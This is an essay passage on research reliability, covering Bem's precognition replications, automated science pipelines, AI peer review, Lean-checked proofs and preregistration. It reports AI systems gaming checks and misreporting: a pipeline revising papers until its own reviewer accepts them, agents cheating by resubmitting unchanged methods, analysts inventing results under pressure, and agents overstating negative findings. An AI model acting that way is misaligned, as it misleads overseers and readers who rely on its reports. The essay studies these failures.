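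Bem had followed the usual rules by running experiments, using standard statistics and meeting the accepted threshold. If he had fixed every analysis in advance and there was no real effect, the chance of eight or more of nine experiments reaching significance would be about one in three billion. Something other than luck must therefore explain the results. Many psychologists suspected that the ordinary freedom to decide how to collect and analyse data makes false positives far more common than 5%. With a false-positive rate of 60% per experiment, for example, eight or more of nine experiments would reach significance about 7% of the time.

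Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French repeated Bem's ninth experiment, which tested whether people remember words better if they practise them after the memory test. They found no effect and sent their paper to the journal that had published Bem's. The editor declined it without review because the journal did not publish replications, whether successful or failed. That policy is at least even-handed, and printing only failed replications would create a different bias. But new findings bring more prestige, so every journal has the same reason to leave replications to others. PLOS ONE published the paper in 2012. Later that year, the journal that had declined it published a replication study by another team, which found no overall effect in seven experiments with more than 3,000 participants.

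The dispute continued because other replications appeared to succeed. A meta-analysis combined the results of 14 studies of the curtain experiment and found a small positive effect. A rule that accepts whatever replicates might therefore have accepted precognition. Sceptics attributed the positive results to flawed methods and unpublished failures, while supporters distrusted the sceptics' replications.

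In the Transparent Psi Project, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues tried to design a study that both sides would have to believe (*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, 2023). A panel of 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it reviewed the plan until they agreed that it was sound and left no room for questionable practices. The team registered the plan and used software that sent the data to a public archive as participants produced them.

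Laboratories in several countries collected 37,836 guesses in trials with erotic pictures over 2,115 sessions. Participants were right about 18,876 times (49.89%). Chance alone would give 18,918 correct guesses on average, and the total would typically vary from that by about 100. At Bem's success rate, participants would have been right about 20,080 times.

Not everyone thinks that such results refute precognition. In *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, Rabeyron (2020) argues that research on psychic phenomena leads to a paradox, which raises the question of whether the scientific method suits the subject. Popper's methodological rule forbids this way of avoiding refutation, and a test can settle a dispute only among people who have agreed to follow that rule.

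The correction took 12 years and attracted less attention than the original claim. Bem had discussed his work on The Colbert Report, an American television show. *The Transparent Psi Project*, an article in The Skeptic, asked where the headlines about the replication were. Defenders of institutions can fairly say, though, that psychologists learned from the affair. According to Kekecs and colleagues, the argument over Bem's results had a defining influence on the reforms that followed. Those reforms included written requirements such as preregistration, so they also support the case for explicit rules.

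### Which written rule would have caught each case

Strevens's iron rule would have kept Dawid's three arguments out of physics journals, but it would not have excluded Bem's work, because Bem ran experiments as the rule requires. A rule that would exclude both has to require more than an experiment.

| Written rule | String theory | Bem's experiments | Cost to good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing without an empirical test | Stops it | Passes them | Theorists cannot publish ideas, such as the Higgs mechanism, decades before anyone can test them |
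| Theorists must say what evidence would make them give up | Stops most versions | Passes them | New theories fail before anyone has worked out their consequences |
| Label untested theories as speculation | Lets it through with a label | Passes them | Small, unless funders treat the label as a rejection |
| Register each study and report every attempt | Does not apply | Probably stops them | Exploratory studies need separate treatment |
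| Rely on a result only after a monitored, independent replication | Stops anyone relying on it | Stops anyone relying on them | Each replication takes a great deal of time and money |

Banning publication of string theory would be the wrong remedy. Kragh pointed out in Munich that Popper himself valued untestable speculation because it might become testable later, as atomic theory did. Labeling string theory as untested would let the research continue and prevent the main error, which is to treat it as established. The label would not settle how many jobs and grants the theory deserves, a question of priorities that no test of acceptability can resolve. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) warns that string theorists may use Dawid's arguments to justify their theory's dominance because the arguments appear objective.

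Bem's case is a reason to have a rule about how researchers conduct and count their tests. The panel wrote a codified rule for a single dispute, and its members could agree on how to test precognition without having to agree on how plausible it was. Demanding stronger evidence for less plausible claims would require agreement on plausibility, and it would hold back surprising truths, as Polanyi's standard of plausibility would. For example, if precognition has a one-in-a-million chance of being real, then results that are 1,000 times more likely if it is real raise that chance only to about one in 1,000, but supporters of precognition would reject the one-in-a-million figure.

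Strict rules are also hard to follow. After James Kennedy, an outside auditor, examined the project, Kekecs and colleagues published a correction listing several departures from their plan. A faulty setting had overwritten the server's access logs every few days, and experimenters had restarted at least five sessions. The team had promised an independent computing auditor but could not find one within its budget. These departures were unlikely to have affected the negative result, but some of them would have cast doubt on evidence for precognition if the study had found any.

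An automated science system could adopt some of these safeguards with little effort by combining study contracts like those of Waks and Glocker with the immediate upload of data. Automation would save less effort on the other safeguards, because the replication needed thousands of sessions with human participants, a panel of rival experts, and auditors with no stake in the outcome. A faster pipeline would also produce more claims that need all three.

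## What happens when machine-written research is reviewed

Few claims get as much scrutiny as psychologists gave precognition. Most papers are read by a few reviewers and then accepted or rejected, and papers written by automated science systems have begun to go through the same process.

### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe The AI Scientist, the pipeline mentioned earlier that writes machine-learning papers. A person gives it a broad research direction, and it then works through four stages:

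1. A language model builds up an archive of research ideas and searches the literature for earlier work.
2. The system writes code and runs experiments as a tree search, which means that it tries several versions at once and continues from the most promising ones.
3. It plots the results and writes the manuscript, while a model that can interpret images comments on the figures.
4. An automated reviewer scores the finished paper.

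The automated reviewer is a language model that writes five separate reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines and combines them into one decision. The team compared its decisions with thousands of human decisions about conference papers. Sakana AI, the company where several of the authors work, reports a balanced accuracy of 69%. This is the average of the share of human-accepted papers that the program also accepts and the share of human-rejected papers that it also rejects, so random guessing would score about 50%.

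By the same measure, one of the two 2021 NeurIPS committees would score about 67% at predicting the other's decisions. The program therefore predicts a committee's decisions about as well as a second committee does, at least if the two sets of papers were equally hard to judge. It did similarly well on papers that appeared after its training data ended, so its score did not come only from outcomes in that data.

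Agreeing with people on 69% of papers is a low standard for a filter. Suppose people accept 230 of 1,000 papers, and the program agrees with them on 69% of the accepted papers and 69% of the rejected ones. It will accept 159 of the 230 and 239 of the other 770, so 60% of the papers it accepts will be ones that people rejected. The comparison also used papers submitted by people. Machine-written papers may have other faults, such as a clear account of an experiment that was not run that way, and agreement on human work does not show that the program would detect them.

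Sakana AI nevertheless used this reviewer to compare papers from older and newer language models, and the newer models' papers scored higher. The trend is good evidence that the papers look better to a reviewer, but it shows how much the science improved only if the same score reflects the same scientific quality in papers from every model.

### What the workshop acceptance shows

With the organisers' permission, the team also submitted three unedited papers to human reviewers at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference, where the standard for acceptance is much lower than at the conference itself. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the usual threshold for acceptance and higher than the scores of 55% of the human-written papers. The team then withdrew the paper, as planned. The other two fell short, and none of the three met the standard of the main conference,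 according to *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review* (2026). The successful paper reported that a technique had failed to improve how neural networks learn, a result that The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026) calls "unusually underwhelming".

The acceptance shows that a pipeline can produce a paper that workshop reviewers find good enough when they judge it like any other. One success in three attempts says little about how often this happens, because it is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 91%. Fujimura (2026) also points out in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that the team "selected the most promising complete output", so the rate for unselected papers is probably lower.

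Selection matters more as papers become easier to produce. If each paper has a 20% chance of passing because reviewers are inconsistent, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three will pass and a 99% chance that at least one of 20 will. A developer who reports only the acceptance will seem to have a capable system in either case.

The acceptance also doesn't show that the result was correct, since the workshop's reviewers judged a manuscript. Fujimura cites a study by Luo and colleagues, which found that leaked test data, misused metrics and after-the-fact selection of results were much easier to detect from a system's logs and code than from its finished paper. Sakana AI lists invented citations, duplicated figures and weak experimental method among its own system's faults.

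### Why one system passed and another failed

Two studies from 2026 with very different designs reached results that seem to contradict each other. *ScientistTwo* reports that one automated reviewer accepted 91.9% of its pipeline's papers and another accepted 72.1%. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues) reports that human experts rejected both of the papers its agents wrote.

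| | ScientistTwo | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Improve on the method in an accepted paper | Answer the open-ended question of an unpublished paper |
| Papers judged | 86, one for each of the problems (out of 107) on which the system found an improvement | 2 |
| Judges | Two automated reviewers | The authors of the unpublished papers |
| What the judges had | The finished manuscript | The manuscript, the knowledge that an agent wrote it, and months of their own work on the question |
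| Result | 91.9% and 72.1% accepted | Both rejected |

The 91.9% comes from ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer that is also part of the pipeline. ScientistTwo revises each draft, and runs further experiments, until ScholarPeer gives it at least 8 out of 10 or the allowed rounds run out. The figure therefore partly measures how well the system has learned to satisfy this reviewer. The 72.1% comes from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had no part in the revisions. A test on 49 of the problems shows how the two diverge:

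| Rounds of review and revision | Papers ScholarPeer accepted | Papers the Stanford reviewer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 (46.9%) | 24 (49.0%) |
| One | 39 (79.6%) | 36 (73.5%) |
| Two | 46 (93.9%) | 34 (69.4%) |

The first round probably improved the papers, since the independent reviewer accepted many more of them afterwards. After the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. That drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the second round improved anything except the ScholarPeer score it was meant to raise.

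The same programs also judged the 107 human-written papers that the problems came from, all of which had been accepted at conferences. ScholarPeer, which had helped to write the machine-written papers, accepted 92% of those and 74% of the human ones. The Stanford reviewer showed the opposite pattern, accepting 72% of the machine-written papers and 88% of the human ones.

The 72.1% also leaves out the 21 problems on which the system found no improvement. If they count as failures, the Stanford reviewer accepted a paper for 58% of the problems. That is still far better than seven earlier systems did. The same reviewer accepted none of their public papers, including three by the version of The AI Scientist that had passed the workshop.

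Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who could not be swayed by presentation. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days, $3,000 of language-model credit, computing time for experiments and web access. The agents could not look up the answers because they were unpublished. The submissions' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

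The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those in the original research. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented the negative results as substantive findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the credit unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with another company's model and software, failed in much the same way.

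The authors' verdicts may be biased, because they knew a machine had written the papers and might prefer their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the papers unambiguously poor. Two papers are also too few to estimate a rejection rate.

A difference in language models does not easily explain the contrast, because Claude Opus 4.8 ran Kirgis and colleagues' main agents and was also one of the two models used in ScientistTwo. Automated reviewers are also not always lenient. The agents asked for AI reviews dozens of times and never received an acceptance. Many of the criticisms in these reviews matched ones the human authors made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

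The task and the judges' knowledge are more likely explanations. ScientistTwo starts from a published method and a benchmark score to beat, whereas the other agents had to decide what would count as an answer. The two studies differed in both the task and the judges' knowledge, so comparing them cannot show which matters more. A direct test would be to send ScientistTwo's 86 papers to the researchers whose results they claim to improve on, which would change the judges but keep the papers the same.

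### When the target can be measured

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied research in which measurement replaces much of the reviewer's work. An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers do not want, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their false beliefs. Public benchmarks already measure many of these failures. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small model, testing them and comparing scores.

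The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which punishes neglect of any one of them. If a method scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is only 0.17. A separate check disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

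Chen and colleagues then tested the results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. Selected methods also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it.

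These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had failed on the open-ended questions. Having a measurable target therefore probably explains much of the difference in results, although the tasks also differed in length and difficulty. An agent that can measure its progress soon learns when an idea has failed. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to judge for themselves whether a small artificial dataset was enough to answer the question, and did so poorly.

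People had done much of the judging in advance by choosing the failures and validating the benchmarks. This mattered because methods that agents tuned to a single benchmark did not carry over to others. The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Few research questions have several tested measures of success, and an operator still needs reviewers for the rest.

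### How review responds to more papers

Conferences already have trouble finding enough reviewers. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. Jessica Hullman mentions reports that submissions in one cycle of the ACL, a leading organisation for language technology, grew from about 10,000 papers to more than 17,000.

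*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) explains why a rise in submissions can lead to still more submissions. In their model, authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are. They submit to a prestigious journal only if the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the value of publishing there, exceeds the cost of submitting. When reviewers make more mistakes, weaker papers have a better chance, so more authors submit. The journal must then overwork its best reviewers or recruit less qualified ones, and reviewers make even more mistakes.

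A simplified example shows the effect of the mistakes. Suppose that every author submits at first and that the journal publishes the fifth of the papers with the highest review scores. If quality and reviewers' errors both follow a bell curve, the chances of acceptance are:

| Typical size of reviewers' errors, relative to the spread in quality | Average paper | Excellent paper (about the top 2%) |
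|---|---|---|
| Half | 3% | 98% |
| Equal | 12% | 79% |
| Double | 17% | 52% |

If publication is worth ten times the cost of submitting, an author needs at least a 10% chance of acceptance for submitting to be worthwhile. Authors who know their papers are average will not submit in the case shown in the first row, but will in the other two.

The loop makes authors and reviewers worse off, while noisier reviews could either help or harm readers. The loop depends on reviewers becoming less accurate as their workload grows. Bergstrom and Gross assume this, and *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) bases a similar assumption in its own model on ICLR data. Each author in the Bergstrom and Gross model has only one manuscript. An operator who can generate hundreds, and who loses little when a journal rejects one, would probably put much more pressure on reviewers than the model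 suggests.

Redesigning the review process might help. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that authors first sort short summaries of one another's papers, about ten in an hour, so that fewer papers need full reviews. In its simulation, a single full review correlates with a paper's quality at only about 0.54. Even if the quick judgements are twice as noisy as a full review, the process accepts about 90% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. But nobody has measured how noisy the quick judgements would be. The simulation also leaves out careless submissions and attempts to game the system, both of which automated systems could multiply.

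### Reviewers who use AI

Many reviewers use AI to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that detects machine-written text, scanned the 75,800 reviews that ICLR received for its 2026 conference and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. It classified only 1% of the submitted papers that way. According to Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, researchers complained of long, vague reviews that cited nonexistent papers.

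*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful approach that AAAI tried. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the literature, then criticised and revised its own review. It produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper. The AI reviews did not include scores or replace any human reviewers.

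In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantage was 0.67 points, for finding technical errors. The AI reviews did worse at keeping minor issues in proportion, and they contained more technical errors. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% thought the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had missed points a person would probably have noticed.

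The survey measures opinions, and only volunteers answered it. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. They may have rated the human reviews more harshly because human reviewers had also scored their papers. However, committee members also rated the AI reviews higher, by a smaller margin. The pilot is good evidence that software can add useful criticism cheaply, but it doesn't show that software can decide what to accept, since the AI reviews made no recommendations.

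*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that peer review should not yet be automated, partly because AI reviewers resemble one another too much. In a test on 60 ICLR papers, different AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. The first figure is close to the correlation of about 0.5 between two human reviewers implied by the model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS scores, after correcting for how generous each reviewer is. The second is more worrying, because it suggests that AI reviewers agree largely about features of a paper that people do not reward.

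AI scores also predicted the conference's decisions less accurately than human scores did. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 real submissions that had at least one human and one AI review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because most reviews were not AI-generated, so the human averages usually combine more reviews. The people who made the decisions may also have ignored reviews that looked machine-written.

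The second reason is that authors can easily manipulate the scores. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of the 60 papers, together with its AI review, and asked for a rewrite. The model ran no new experiments, but its rewrites raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about 25 cents each. Most changes were stylistic, such as more uses of "robust" and "may", and some of the more substantial ones added interpretations that the experiments did not support. An increase of this size will not get a bad paper accepted, but it could lift many borderline papers above a threshold.

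Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers are also inconsistent and biased, but argue that human errors are spread over many people and partly cancel out, while a rewrite that appeals to one AI reviewer tends to appeal to others. A human author may launder a few papers a year this way. A pipeline that revises every draft until an automated reviewer approves it launders papers by design, whether or not its builder intends to cheat.

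### Whether an automated system can rely on review today

Human reviewers cannot keep up with the number of papers these systems could produce. One pipeline running continuously at FARS's speed would write about 3,800 papers a year. At three reviews per paper, those would need about 11,500 reviews, or 15% of the number ICLR collected for its 2026 conference. Automated reviewers could handle that volume, but their approval is weak evidence of a paper's quality once a system has been revising its papers to obtain it.

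For now, an operator should use review to find faults, not treat acceptance as proof that a result is reliable. Automated criticism costs little and is often correct, as the AAAI pilot and the reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest. A score is more informative if the reviewer had no part in the revisions and the operator reports every attempt, as a study contract would require. Fujimura's system comes close to meeting these conditions. A model from a different family reran each of its five studies from the records and found problems of interpretation, which the agent then corrected. Fujimura published all five papers. But the external reviewers who placed them at or near workshop level were also AI models, and they read only the papers.

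Where a good measure of success exists, a benchmark the system has not seen is a better filter than either kind of reviewer. Judging answers to open-ended questions still takes people who know the subject well enough to recognise a shallow one. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each one took experts days to grade.

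## What explicit rules achieve, and what searching against them does

The agents that failed at open-ended questions did well when a benchmark could measure their progress. Mathematics has an even clearer target, because a program can check whether a proof is valid. Other sciences have no check this definite, but particle physicists, medical researchers and psychologists have tried strict written rules, with mixed results.

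### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program rejects the proof unless every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that built a benchmark from open conjectures, requires solutions in this form because "an accepted proof is a proof".

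On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. For an earlier, much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had formalised the proofs in Lean and taken responsibility for their correctness. In the October release, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

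OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. The mathematician Alex Townsend said the company should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician, Andrew Sutherland, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs nobody has checked in Lean.

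Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The failures matter much more for the unchecked proofs. Suppose a model produces 300 valid proofs and 3,700 flawed ones. A checker that never accepts a flawed proof will pass exactly 300, however many flawed ones there are. Human readers who miss the flaw in 2% of the bad proofs will pass another 74, so about one in five of the proofs they accept will be wrong. A system can therefore search as widely as possible against a sound proof checker without making the accepted proofs less reliable, but if the filter is imperfect, a wider search with a lower success rate lets in a larger share of errors.

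### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean checks a proof against the statement written in code, which may differ from what a mathematician meant. For convenience, Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as zero. Suppose a careless user asks a system to prove that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In ordinary mathematics no such number exists, but the system can choose x = 0, and Lean will accept the proof. A system that searches for any proof that compiles is likely to find such gaps.

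A recent dispute concerns a less obvious gap of this kind. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Proving this is part of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the code proves only "weak existence", which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. If the critic is right, the proof is valid but does not answer the prize question, and only people who knew the official description could notice this.

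The written paper may also contain a different argument from the code. For example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The chatbot was supposed to turn this proof into Lean code, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the code had compiled might have concluded that the bad proof was sound.

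Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of its input than of its output. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

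This does not affect the main theorem, which the code still proves. But mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper might assume that Lean has checked it. Software cannot remove this risk entirely. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that shows where the formal proof uses each lemma and definition. This makes parts of the correspondence easier to inspect, but a reader still has to compare the formal proof with the text.

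Proof checkers cannot determine whether a theorem is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at 30 of the 722 manuscripts in his own area and considered seven of them notable. Only one was formally verified. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages, although solving the problem was supposed to give them new tools for understanding fluids. Lean's rule is close to ideal for an operator who only needs to know that a theorem is true, but an operator who wants understanding also needs readers.

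### The five-sigma rule and the fast neutrinos

Outside mathematics, a written rule can usually only limit errors, not exclude them. Particle physicists use one of the strictest such rules. By convention, they claim a discovery only if a signal is at least five standard deviations ("five sigma") above what they would expect without a new particle. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong in about one in 3.5 million experiments. The two teams that announced the Higgs boson in 2012 had each reached about that level.

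The five-sigma threshold is high partly to correct in advance for how widely physicists search for signals. At three sigma, random noise produces a signal about once in 740 tries. A team that examines 1,000 independent energy ranges therefore has a 74% chance of finding at least one such signal even if there is nothing to find. At five sigma, that chance falls to about 0.03%.

In 2011 a result passed this threshold and was wrong. The OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, travelling 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team put the total uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was significant at six sigma. If correct, it would have contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity.

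The team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got almost the same answer. Early in 2012 it found that a badly connected fibre-optic cable had delayed the time signal to the detector's clock, which made the neutrinos seem early. A second fault, in the clock itself, had partly hidden the effect of the first. After correcting both, the team found no significant difference between the neutrinos' speed and the speed of light. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, had meanwhile timed neutrinos from the same beam and found nothing unusual.

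This threshold limits only the errors that somebody has included in the calculation. More data would have made the OPERA result look stronger, since the loose cable affected every measurement in the same way. The rule did not cause the mistake, and it works well against flukes, but physicists discovered this error by other means. The OPERA team doubted its own result and publicly asked for help finding the fault, and nearly everyone else was sceptical because relativity had passed so many tests. An automated laboratory that reported every five-sigma result would have published the measurement, and might then have used it to choose its next experiments.

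### Plans that researchers register in advance

Medical researchers have tried to control what people do with their data before they calculate a significance level. Around 2000, researchers began registering US clinical trials in a public database, and they had to name each trial's primary outcome, the main measure of success. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

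| | Trials | Significant benefit on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Published before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| Published in 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Before registration, researchers could measure several outcomes and present whichever improved as the main one they had planned to test. The later trials support this explanation, since about half of them found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Under the old practice, many of those trials might have counted as successes.

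But the trials were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so other differences could account for part of the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved by 2000, which left new treatments less room to do better, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. These differences do less to explain why so many later trials found benefits on measures other than the primary outcome.

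Some psychology journals offer a stricter format called a Registered Report. Reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 such papers with the first in 152 ordinary ones. The data supported 44% of the hypotheses in the Registered Reports and 96% in the ordinary papers.

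The 96% success rate in ordinary papers is implausibly high for honest tests. If studies have 80% power, only 80% of them will be positive even if every hypothesis is true. With the same power and the usual 5% false positive rate, the 44% success rate in Registered Reports would mean that about half of their hypotheses were true. For the ordinary papers, either journals rejected most of the failures, or authors left them unpublished or adjusted their analyses until they got positive results.

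Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose a Registered Report when they doubt a claim and want a result that nobody can dismiss. More than half of the 71 papers were replications, which often test doubtful findings. But even the papers that tested new ideas had a success rate of only 50%. The format probably reduces false positives, but we can't tell by how much from comparing papers whose authors chose their own format.

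A later study seemed to prove the value of such rules directly. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by John Protzko, Jon Krosnick and colleagues, appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2023. Four laboratories each discovered new effects using large samples, preregistration and open materials, then repeated one another's experiments. By the paper's main measure, 86% of the replications succeeded, which Protzko and colleagues attributed to these practices.

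The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The authors had stated that they preregistered the analyses, but they had not preregistered the ones behind the claim in the title. According to the retraction notice, they had originally planned to study a different question, and they chose some measures and analyses when they already knew the data. They agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disputed the journal's other concerns. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, so it could not have shown that the practices caused the high success rate.

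The paper's central analysis had not followed the preregistration rule, so the retraction does not show that preregistration fails. But the reviewers and editors accepted a statement they could have checked against the registered plan. The error came to light because other researchers, including Berna Devezer, made that comparison. A study contract like the one Waks and Glocker propose would let software make the same comparison.

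### What searching does to a fixed threshold

If there is no real effect and someone runs n independent analyses at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 64% for 20 analyses and over 99% for 100.

Dividing the threshold by the number of analyses, known as the Bonferroni correction, restores the original error rate. The last column of the table shows how this correction lowers the chance of detecting a real effect that a single test would detect 80% of the time.

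| Analyses | Chance of at least one false positive | Corrected threshold | Chance that one corrected test detects the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 59% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 41% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0005 | 25% |

These figures assume independent analyses. Different analyses of the same data usually overlap, so 100 of them might carry only as much risk as 20 independent ones, and a correction for all 100 would then be too strict. Either way, the reader needs to know how many analyses there were.

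Software can do 100 careful analyses, which human researchers rarely have time for. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) attributes the danger to having many defensible ways to run a study when each extra run takes few resources. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks also take few resources to run, but their standard test sets leave fewer choices in how to test.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured how AI analysts respond when an operator pushes them towards a particular answer. The study used four language models and three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers take longer to finish a task, and whether people who watch more TV news hold political views that fit their ideology more closely. All analysts working on a question received the same data and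 had to estimate the same quantity. They differed only in the model used and in which of five wordings of the instructions they received.

A separate AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs, including the code, and rejected those with invented results or invalid methods.

| What the instructions said about the hypothesis | Share of runs that the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| It is implausible | 21% |
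| Nothing either way | 23% |
| It is plausible | 22% |
| Look for support within normal practice | 53% |
| Search aggressively for support | 57% |

The share of analysts who declared the hypothesis supported differed between the most sceptical and the most aggressive instructions by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for programming. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made little difference. Bertran and colleagues note that studies of human analysts similarly found only a weak association between prior beliefs and results.

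Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. An operator who wants a particular answer can also rerun the analysis until an approved run gives that answer. If the auditor rejects 57% of runs, it takes 2.3 attempts on average to get an approved one. Each approved analysis may be defensible by itself, but the fault is in selecting one for its answer, which an auditor who examines one run at a time cannot see.

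The auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and between 26% and 48% of the other analysts' runs. The experiment does not show whether Sonnet's lower rejection rate reflects better work or blind spots it shared with the auditor.

A natural response is to ask authors for more robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with different reasonable choices. The earlier estimate that economists would need about 7,000 checks instead of 50 comes from a 2026 paper by Fishman and Sekeres. According to Hullman, they assume that true results are more likely than false ones to pass each check, and that AI greatly reduces the effort of running a check.

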